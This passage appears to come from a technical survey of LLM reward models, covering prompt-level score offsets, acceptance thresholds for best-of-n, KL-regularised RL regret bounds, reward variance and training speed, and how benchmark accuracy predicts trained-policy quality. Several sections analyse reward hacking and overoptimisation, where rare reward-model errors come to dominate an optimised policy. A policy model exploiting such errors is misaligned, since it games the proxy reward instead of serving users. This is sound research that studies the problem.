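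A model with a higher overall score can do worse on this test. The model with the best overall score, 84.1, got 81.2 on Ties, while another with 80.5 overall got 90.6. Training data also had a large effect. Among reward models built on one Qwen model, the best trained on one preference collection scored 62.4, the best trained on another scored 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6.

A good Ties score suggests that a cut-off chosen for one prompt would have some room for error. But the test only measures gaps between answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would leave the result unchanged. The test therefore can't show whether one cut-off works for all prompts.

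### How comparable real scores are

A real network has to produce some offset for each prompt, and the ones it produces turn out to be partly informative.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open reward models on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated four answers per prompt from 0 to 4. They pooled the answers and kept the 30% that each model scored highest. The kept answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. The three models trained on pairs did slightly worse, at 3.20 to 3.27, than the three trained on ratings.

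Most of the shortfall came from comparisons between prompts. Keeping each model's order within prompts but choosing better how many answers to take from each would have raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would have added at most 0.055. (Each answer had a single rater, so some of this is noise that no model could predict.)

Fixed cut-offs also transferred badly between data sets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2, a later data set. Better answers in HelpSteer2 could explain part of the increase. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores on HelpSteer2 but about 0% of the variance in human ratings, which is more direct evidence of unwanted offsets.

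They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 pairs with several losses, five times each, and tested it on HelpSteer.

| Training target | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 68.1% | 3.22 |
| Ratings, with pair averages shuffled between prompts | 66.4% | 3.14 |
| Rating gaps only | 65.0% | 3.16 |
| Bradley-Terry | 66.8% | 3.04 |

Training on ratings beat Bradley-Terry training by 0.18 points in pooled selection but by only 0.016 in best-of-four, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In a second experiment, with four rated answers per training prompt, the model that learned only rating gaps had the highest accuracy within prompts, 76.1% against 75.3% for the model trained on full ratings. But the top 30% of answers by its scores had a lower average rating than the full-ratings model's top 30%, 3.23 against 3.35, so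 choosing between these two models by pairwise accuracy would have meant choosing the worse one for filtering.

### Absolute labels and the outside option

The most direct remedy is to ask judges whether each answer is acceptable and train on their replies with a proper loss such as the logistic loss. The regret bound above then applies. Each training answer needs a label, and the prompts need to cover the kinds that the developer expects. Lee and colleagues treated prompt-level differences in ratings as a nuisance for ranking, but here the model should learn them too, unless they only reflect the raters' habits.

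Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, get absolute information from comparisons instead. Judges see several answers and may reject them all, a choice known in economics as the outside option. Let $R_i$ be the reward of answer $i$ minus the prompt's standard for acceptability. Then

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

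This is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra competitor whose score is always 0. A positive $R_i$ means judges would choose the answer over no answer more than half the time. The standard can vary by prompt, so judges may be stricter about a factual question than about a poem.

Offsets now affect the loss. In the worked example, judges would reject both A and B 4% of the time, and both C and D 71% of the time. The faulty scores predict 24% for each prompt, so training would correct them. The extra cost is small if a developer is already collecting comparisons. Rho and Lee note that one public data set already let judges reject both answers, but its makers discarded the comparisons in which judges did so.

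Rebalancing the training data can make a fixed score threshold reject answers it should accept. Suppose judges reject both answers 20% of the time and choose each answer 40% of the time, and a developer resamples so that all three outcomes are equally common. Every learned score then falls by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so a threshold of 0 rejects answers that would have scored between 0 and 0.69 without resampling. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, and a developer who knows the original proportions can add the shift back.

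A cut-off for best-of-n also has to rise with $n$, because the highest of many noisy scores is more likely to be an overestimate. Rho and Lee collect scores on hard prompts, where acceptable answers are rare. If $F(r)$ is the share of these scores at or below $r$, they choose the cut-off $\tau_n$ so that $F(\tau_n)^n = F(0)$. If 90% of single answers score at or below 0, only the top 0.66% of scores pass the cut-off for 16 samples.

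The experiment used film reviews, with simulated judges and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Under ordinary best-of-n with a cut-off at 0, false acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. Sampling up to two batches of 16 with the stricter cut-offs reduced them to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The absolute rates are hard to interpret, because the reported precision of 88% would imply about 1,750 accepted answers from 1,000 test prompts. A stricter cut-off reduces false acceptances with almost any informative score, so the number of good answers it rejects also matters.

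### Baselines, recalibration and escalation

Subtracting the score of a baseline answer to the same prompt removes the offset without retraining. If every baseline is just barely acceptable, a threshold of zero on the difference can then be used for all prompts. But this requires a barely acceptable answer for each new prompt, and using typical answers instead can make the accepted answers worse. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of 12 generated answers to each prompt, the average rating of the top 30% fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

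In the worked example, subtracting each prompt's average from the true rewards turns 3 and 1 into 1 and −1, and also turns −1 and −3 into 1 and −1. This removes the information that one prompt's answers are all good and the other's are all bad. It is less clear whether this matters for training on the selected answers. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between policies trained on data filtered with and without the subtraction.

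Recalibration keeps the score and uses held-out labels to convert it into a probability. Bhope and colleagues use isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing function that best matches the observed success rates. Choosing only a cut-off can take very few labels. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) studied a model that picks an answer from a menu or rejects the whole menu. On arithmetic questions, a cut-off chosen on 20 labelled cases raised correct rejections from 7% to 79% on new cases. When the menu did contain the right answer, accuracy fell from 99% to 97%.

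That worked because the scores already separated good menus from bad ones. An increasing function of the score can move the cut-off but can't change the answers' ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried calibrators that took the prompt's average reference score as a second input and found no clear improvement over raw scores on held-out prompts.

A reject option adds a third choice for uncertain cases, such as asking a person. Suppose the loss is 10 for a false acceptance, 1 for a false rejection and 0.5 for a human check. Expected loss is then lowest if the system accepts answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.95, rejects those below 0.5 and asks a person about the rest. This needs no labels beyond those for calibration, but the probabilities must be accurate near two cut-offs instead of one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tries a version without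 a separate reward model, in which the language model is prompted to answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold.

### Quantile cut-offs and adaptive stopping

A developer can avoid the offset problem by keeping a fixed share of the answers to each prompt, such as the top tenth. This within-prompt quantile only requires the reward model to rank each prompt's answers correctly. Sriraman and Block's method, which draws from the top $1/M$ of samples, uses such a cut-off. But a quantile cut-off accepts the same share of answers whether they are all excellent or all terrible. In the worked example, keeping the better half for each prompt accepts A and C, which again gets half the decisions wrong.

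Adaptive stopping tries to save samples on prompts where a good answer turns up early. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat it as a classic search problem. If each sample costs $c$, the best rule stops once the highest score so far reaches the value $\tau$ that solves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat r(x,y)-\tau,\,0)\big] = c.$$

When the best score so far equals $\tau$, the expected improvement from one more sample equals its cost. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises $\tau$ by the same amount, so it doesn't change when to stop. Doubling the scores does, because it doubles the improvements but not the cost. This kind of stopping therefore needs accurate score gaps, but it doesn't need scores for different prompts to share a zero.

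The distribution of scores is unknown in practice, and Kalayci and colleagues find that reward levels vary too much between prompts for a fixed cut-off to work. For each prompt, they estimate $\kappa$, the 99th percentile of scores, and give an answer with score $r$ an acceptance rate of $\min\{1, 2\sigma(r-\kappa)\}$. An answer that scores $\kappa$ or higher is treated as certain to satisfy the user, and one that scores 1 below $\kappa$ is given a 54% chance.

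On 200 prompts, with four language models and two reward models, their method matched the acceptance rates of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer samples. But these rates are based on the reward model's own scores, and the benchmark is relative to what the language model can produce, so if all its answers to a prompt are bad, the method still accepts the best of them. *BEACON* (2025) likewise stops sampling when the expected gain no longer justifies another sample, and proves that its rule is optimal if scores follow a normal distribution.

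A fixed threshold can work when a score means much the same thing for every problem. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses one to return the first answer whose verifier score passes it. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this method was more accurate with an average of about two samples than an adaptive majority vote was with any number of samples.

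Stopping early can also protect against overoptimisation. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers the average true quality of answers at each quantile of the reward-model score. If this curve rises and then falls, as it does for the top-error model from the discussion of best-of-n, the quality of best-of-n has a single peak as $n$ grows. The developer can stop at the first $n$ where another sample no longer helps, because no larger $n$ will do better. To find that point, the developer needs quality labels for answers across the score range, including the very top. The guarantee can fail when quality is averaged over prompts, because easy and hard prompts may peak at different places and give the combined curve several turning points.

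## Reinforcement learning against a learned reward

Perfect Bradley-Terry training produces the score gaps that reinforcement learning requires. If the gaps are slightly wrong, the damage depends on $\beta$, the range of the scores and how long reinforcement learning runs.

### The optimal policy and its regret

Fix one prompt, and write $J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the KL-penalised objective with reward $r$. A short proof that the reweighted reference policy is optimal also gives the regret of every other policy. Let

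$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_r}, \qquad Z_r = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_r(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z_r$. With this in place of $r$ in the objective, the reference policy cancels:

$$J_r(\pi) = \beta\log Z_r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum, and the objective for any other policy $\pi$ is lower by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. This difference is the regularised policy regret, which counts the KL penalty as well as the reward.

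A policy can earn more reward than the optimum of the regularised objective and still have higher regularised regret. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, their true rewards are 2 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy for the regularised objective earns an average reward of 1.76. If the reward model doubles both scores, the resulting policy earns 1.96, but its regularised regret is 0.07 rather than 0 because it moves too far from the reference policy. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) makes the related point that a learning algorithm that does very well on regularised regret may still be suboptimal on ordinary regret.

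The formula describes an ideal optimiser, and trained policies may not match it. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) tested one consequence of the formula, that the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards should be a weighted product of the policies for the individual rewards. It combined small language models, each trained on one reward, and compared the result with a model trained directly on the weighted sum. The combined model recovered most of the gain from training, often with errors no larger than the difference between two training runs.

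In the ideal case, the formula also covers policies trained directly on preference pairs, because Tang and colleagues prove that the equivalence behind DPO holds for every loss in their family.

### From reward error to policy regret

Let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r(y)$ be the reward model's error, $\pi^\star$ the optimal policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the optimal policy for the learned one. Since $J_r(\pi) = J_{\hat r}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$,

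$$J_r(\pi^\star) - J_r(\hat\pi) = \big[J_{\hat r}(\pi^\star) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[e].$$

The bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. Dropping it leaves

$$\text{regularised regret} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[e].$$

Regret therefore comes from overrating the learned policy's answers or underrating the ideal policy's answers. A prompt offset adds the same amount to both averages, so it cancels. In the doubling example, the errors are 2 and 0, the bound is 0.20, and the actual regret is 0.07.

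Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, attribute this argument to earlier work and improve on it. They move gradually from the true reward to the learned one. Let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy for the reward $r + te$, so that $\pi_0=\pi^\star$ and $\pi_1=\hat\pi$. Differentiating the regret along this path gives, with a slightly sharper constant than theirs,

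$$\text{regularised regret} = \frac1\beta\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)\,dt \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\max_{0\le t\le1}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e).$$

The regret bound now depends on the square of the error. If every score is within 0.1 of the true reward, the older bound is 0.2 for any $\beta$. The new bound is $0.01/(2\beta)$, which is 0.005 at $\beta=1$ but 0.5 at $\beta=0.01$, where the older bound is tighter. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same interpolation for reward models trained with privacy protection.

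The change from squared to linear dependence is real, not a weakness of the proofs. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and a learner knows that one is better by $\Delta$ but not which. Its safest choice is to keep them equally likely, which gives a regularised regret of $\beta\log\cosh(\Delta/2\beta)$. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its lower bound on this expression. A strong KL penalty makes small reward errors nearly harmless. At $\beta=1$, reducing $\Delta$ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the regret about a hundredfold, from 0.12 to 0.0012. At $\beta=0.01$, the same change cuts it only about elevenfold, from 0.49 to 0.043.

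### How rare errors take over

These bounds measure errors on the answers that $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ give, whereas preference data usually show how large the errors are on the reference policy's answers. The two can be very different. If all scores for a prompt lie within a range $R$, then

$$\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

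Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a kind of answer by at most $n$. In reinforcement learning, the limit is exponential in $R/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ squares it.

Suppose one in a million answers from the reference policy has a flaw that makes it worth 0, and all the others are worth 2. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the flawed ones a 6.

| $\beta$ | Share of flawed answers in the optimal policy | Average true reward | Samples for best-of-n to return as many |
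|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 2.00 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.99 | about 3,000 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.20 | 2.3 million |

This reward model misorders about two pairs in a million, and its surrogate regret on the reference policy's answers is about 0.000006 nats. No realistic test set would reveal the flaw. Reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.25 has the same effect as best-of-n with two million samples, which no developer would run.

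The table gives the policy that optimises the objective perfectly. A real training run might never sample an answer this rare, in which case it could not learn to favour it. Nothing in the objective provides this protection, which depends on training stopping early or searching poorly.

Zhao and colleagues give a general bound that combines the error with coverage. If no policy under consideration raises an answer's probability more than $C$-fold, the regret is at most $2C$ times the average absolute error on the reference policy's answers. Better algorithms cannot entirely remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues proved a lower bound in their study of best-of-n that applies to any method that works from the reference policy and the scores, including reinforcement learning on those scores.

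### The right order is not enough

An error in scale can remove most of the gain from reinforcement learning, even if the reward model orders every pair correctly. For example, with three equally likely answers worth 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy under the true scores gives the answers 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, which raises the expected true reward from 1 to 1.58. If the reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2 instead, the order is the same but the expected true reward reaches only 1.07.

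Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 fixes this, and adjusting $\beta$ can correct any other change of scale too. Some training recipes correct for scale automatically. The ones that Hamidieh and colleagues used for rewards computed by a program discard the reward's scale, so the trained policy ends up roughly the same distance from the reference policy whichever reward is used.

A nonlinear distortion is harder to undo. If the scores are 0, 1.9 and 2, the order is still right, but the policy treats the middle answer as nearly equal to the best one. The policy based on the true scores has a KL divergence of 0.27 from the reference policy. A developer who tunes $\beta$ to reach the same divergence with the distorted scores gets an expected reward of 1.47 instead of 1.58. Choosing $\beta$ to maximise the original objective instead still leaves a regularised regret of about 0.09.

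With a very small $\beta$, both policies would give the best answer almost every time, and the distortion would no longer matter. But a small $\beta$ also allows rare errors to dominate.

### What a small logistic loss guarantees about gaps

The logistic loss is proper, so its surrogate regret bounds the error in the predicted win probability as well as controlling the order. For one pair, let $u$ be the true reward gap and $\hat u$ the learned gap, so that the true win probability is $p=\sigma(u)$ and the predicted one is $q=\sigma(\hat u)$. Pinsker's inequality bounds $|p-q|$ in terms of the regret, and dividing by the slope of the sigmoid turns this into a bound on $|u-\hat u|$.

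The division is expensive, because the sigmoid is almost flat for large gaps: doubling a gap from 4 to 8 raises the win rate only from 98.2% to 99.97%. If neither gap exceeds $B$ in size, the slope is at least $\sigma'(B)=\sigma(B)\sigma(-B)$, which is roughly $e^{-B}$, and

$$\text{root-mean-square gap error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma'(B)}\sqrt{\tfrac12\times\text{surrogate regret}}.$$

With gaps up to 4, a surrogate regret of 0.0002 nats guarantees only that the gap error is at most about 0.57. The same regret limits the excess share of misordered pairs to 0.02.

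Going straight from the KL divergence to the gap, without Pinsker's inequality, gives a better result. The divergence on one pair is at least $\tfrac12\sigma'(B)(u-\hat u)^2$, so

$$\text{root-mean-square gap error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{surrogate regret}}{\sigma'(B)}}.$$

The next table compares the two for a surrogate regret of 0.0002 nats.

| Largest gap $B$ | Bound through Pinsker's inequality | Direct bound |
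|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 29.8 | 1.09 |

The direct bound still grows exponentially, but its exponent grows half as fast. It is also nearly tight. For example, if every true gap is 4 and every learned gap is 3.85, the surrogate regret is about 0.0002 nats.

It is now possible to connect pairwise training to reinforcement learning. Suppose both answers in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy. The mean squared gap error is then twice the variance of $e$ under that policy. Reweighting can increase this variance at most $e^{B/\beta}$-fold, so the squared-error bound gives

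$$\text{regularised regret} \;\le\; \frac{e^{B/\beta}}{2\beta\,\sigma'(B)}\times\text{surrogate regret}.$$

The logistic loss is therefore consistent for KL-penalised reinforcement learning if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, rewards have a limited range, $\beta$ is fixed and the optimiser finds the best policy. The regret bound doesn't involve a square root of the excess loss, but its constant is very large. With $B=4$ and an excess loss of 0.0002 nats, the bound is 0.31 at $\beta=1$ and 34 at $\beta=0.5$, which is more than eight times the range of rewards.

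### Choosing comparisons that reveal the gaps

In some training, judges keep labelling new answers as the policy improves. Many such methods compare an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Once the current policy is much better, it wins almost every time, and the comparisons no longer show how to improve it. One remedy, which Sun and colleagues advise, is to compare answers that are close in reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this remedy to such training.

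Their algorithm takes the second answer from a recent version of the policy and periodically updates that version. The proof relies on an answer's win rate being informative as long as the answer is not much better than its rival. If its reward is at most one unit higher than the rival's, its shortfall in reward from the best answer is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true reward. The number of comparisons the algorithm needs then grows as a power of $R_{\max}$ instead of exponentially. The guarantee is for plain reward, without the KL penalty.

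Zhao and colleagues address coverage instead. Their method trains a reward model on pairs from the reference policy, uses it to train an intermediate policy, then collects more pairs from that policy and retrains on all the pairs. The initial stage needs a number of comparisons proportional to $D^2/\beta^2$, where $D$ measures how far two reward models that nearly agree on the reference policy's answers can disagree elsewhere, ignoring any offset that depends only on the prompt. The later stage needs a number proportional to $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ to reach a regularised regret of $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore doubles the comparisons needed in that stage, whereas in earlier analyses it quadrupled them. Poor coverage no longer multiplies the number of comparisons needed for high precision, but a wide range of rewards still does, because both counts contain a factor of $e^B$.

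### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

These bounds compare optimal policies and don't account for training time, but developers usually stop training after a few passes over the prompts. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how quickly the true reward rises when a policy-gradient algorithm maximises a learned reward.

The quantity that matters is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers from the current policy to one prompt. A simple policy shows why. Give each answer $y$ its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and let its probability be proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. At the start of training, when the KL penalty has no effect yet, the gradient changes $\theta_y$ at the rate

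$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\big).$$

If every likely answer scores close to the average, all these rates are close to zero and the objective is nearly flat. Answers with extreme scores don't change this if their probability $\pi(y)$ is tiny.

The same calculation shows that the true reward initially rises at the rate $\sum_y \pi(y)^2(\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r])(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r])$. For three equally likely answers worth 0, 1 and 2, this works out as follows.

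| Learned scores | Pairwise accuracy | Initial speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 100% | 0.222 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 100% | 0.022 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 67% | 0.111 |

Training against the reward model that swaps the two worse answers raises the true reward five times as fast as training against the perfectly accurate model with compressed scores.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models that generate an answer token by token. For any prompt and any reward function, including the true reward, let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the expected reward has risen by $\gamma$. Then

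$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\hat r(x,y))\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the average is over the training prompts. Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof has to show that the gradient not only starts small but also stays small for a while, which it does because the higher derivatives vanish too.

The constant $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the penalty weight and the network, and its denominator includes 8 times the square of the maximum answer length. For answers of up to 512 tokens, this factor alone divides the bound by about two million, so the bound describes a tendency and can't predict how many steps a run will take.

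Their other main theorem separates speed from accuracy. For any starting policy and any prompt with a suitably good answer, there are two reward models with opposite properties:

- A perfectly accurate model makes $t_\gamma$ as long as one likes. It puts all the answers in the right order but squeezes their scores into a tiny interval.
- A model with pairwise accuracy of at most $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers, makes $t_\gamma$ at most a constant divided by the starting probability of the good answer. It gives that answer the top score and puts almost everything else in the wrong order.

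The full theorem covers nearly every pair of accuracies, so high accuracy is not a disadvantage. At almost any accuracy, a policy learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others.

The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The theorem that separates speed from accuracy also assumes the simple policy described above, with one adjustable number per answer. Changing the number for one answer in that policy has no effect on similar answers, whereas adjusting a neural network for one answer does affect similar ones.

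Multiplying the scores of the squeezed model in the theorem by a large number would restore their variance. But Razin and colleagues point out that an accurate model's scores can also vary widely overall but little across the starting policy's answers, with high scores only for answers that this policy almost never gives. Rescaling to a fixed range doesn't help there. When training estimates gradients from samples, rescaling also amplifies the noise, and it did not change their results in preliminary tests.

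### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on response pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The models differed in the share of prompts whose pairs came from the starting policy, a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. For the other prompts, the pairs came from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. They put all the scores on a common scale before the policy-gradient runs.

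| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

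The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Accurate models also reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy than the faster models did.

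After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. This difference depends heavily on the sixth model, which is artificial. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five trained models in the same order, so only the artificial model can separate the two explanations. That model also gives almost no signal on half the prompts, which is an extreme kind of low variance.

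Four repetitions with a smaller, one-billion-parameter Pythia model gave weaker results. The table shows correlations after one epoch. The combined measure averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers.

| Experiment | Variance and increase in learned score | Variance and increase in true reward | Own-answer accuracy and increase in true reward | Combined measure and increase in true reward |
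|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, different score scaling | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance predicts how fast the learned score rises, as the theory implies. It predicts the true reward much less well, and under the different scaling it did worse than accuracy on the policy's own answers. The combination of the two did best in most experiments. Each experiment used so few reward models that the individual correlations are rough.

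### The same reward model for different policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may work poorly for another. Razin and colleagues prove this for two groups of starting policies with equal expected reward. The first group gives one good answer fairly often and another almost never, and the second group does the reverse. If a reward model scores only one of these answers highly, the group that often gives that answer improves quickly and the other improves arbitrarily slowly.

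They then trained several language models with four public reward models. The best reward model was different for each of three starting policies with about one billion parameters, although for one of them the top two were too close to separate. For three policies with about three billion parameters, the same reward model was best each time, again with one near-tie. It also had the highest score of the four on the original RewardBench.

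RM-Gemma-2B shows why high reward variance alone is not enough. It had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training against it raised its own score the most. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers, and training the one-billion-parameter Pythia policy against it increased the true reward by 0.108, compared with 0.176 for the best reward model.

### Flat at the start and flat at the end

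Developers also use reward variance to choose prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, and so samples high-variance prompts more often. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes similar methods that discard prompts on which the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. These methods speed up learning on the supplied reward, whether or not it is accurate.

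A flat objective can be a good sign at the end of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives a link between flatness where training ends and the accuracy of the reward model there. In the paper's experiments, gradient size and reward accuracy were correlated, and penalising large gradients led to policies with a higher win rate according to a GPT judge. This is compatible with the results on reward variance, which show that flatness around the starting policy delays learning. Around the final policy, it may mean that training has stopped where the scores are still reliable.

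## How well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose one by its pairwise accuracy on a benchmark. In theory, errors too rare to lower accuracy noticeably can still ruin the trained policy. The examples that show this are constructed, though, and real reward models may make more ordinary mistakes.

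To test how well accuracy predicts policy quality, researchers optimise a policy against each of several reward models, measure each policy's true reward, and correlate it with the reward model's accuracy. Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well the ranking by accuracy agrees with the ranking by true reward.

### Using one reward model as the truth

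Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the usual way to measure the true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which is to define it as the score given by a large reward model. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored those policies with the large model. As optimisation went on, these scores rose at first and later fell. The large model's scores may not match what people want, but because they define the true reward within the experiment, the true reward of every answer is known.

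In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used this method to test accuracy itself. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as learned reward models, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy as how often the learned model agreed with the truth model on answer pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

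They optimised Llama-3-8B against every reward model in two ways. One was best-of-1280. The other was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. They ran it without a KL penalty. If $J$ is the average score under the truth model, their measure of success is

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the learned reward model, and $\pi^\star$ the policy optimised against the truth model with the same settings. The paper calls this a measure of regret, but higher is better. It is the share of the possible gain that the policy retains, so a positive correlation with accuracy means that accuracy is useful.

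| Accuracy against retained gain | Best-of-1280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row scores only the most accurate of the nine learned models. The score is 1 if that model led to the best of the nine policies, ½ if it led to the second best, ⅓ if it led to the third best, and so on. Choosing a reward model at random would score 0.31 on average. Choosing the most accurate one is therefore much better than choosing at random, but it often doesn't lead to the best policy.

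Wen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.75 between reward model accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, which is stronger than the weak relationship they describe. They have better support for their point that reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

In this experiment, it is less clear that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts PPO results. The PPO runs were repeated with several penalty weights, including zero again.

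| Weight of the KL penalty | Spearman correlation | Average reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

With the same reward models, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 without the penalty and 0.61 with it, a difference about as large as the gap between PPO and best-of-n. The Pearson correlation was higher without the penalty, at 0.70 compared with 0.64. A moderate penalty seems to make PPO more predictable overall, although the most accurate reward model produced the best policy less often with the penalty than without it.

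### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

A simple model gives a baseline for these numbers. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. If an answer's learned score is $c$ above average, its true reward is on average $dc$ above average, where

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}.$$

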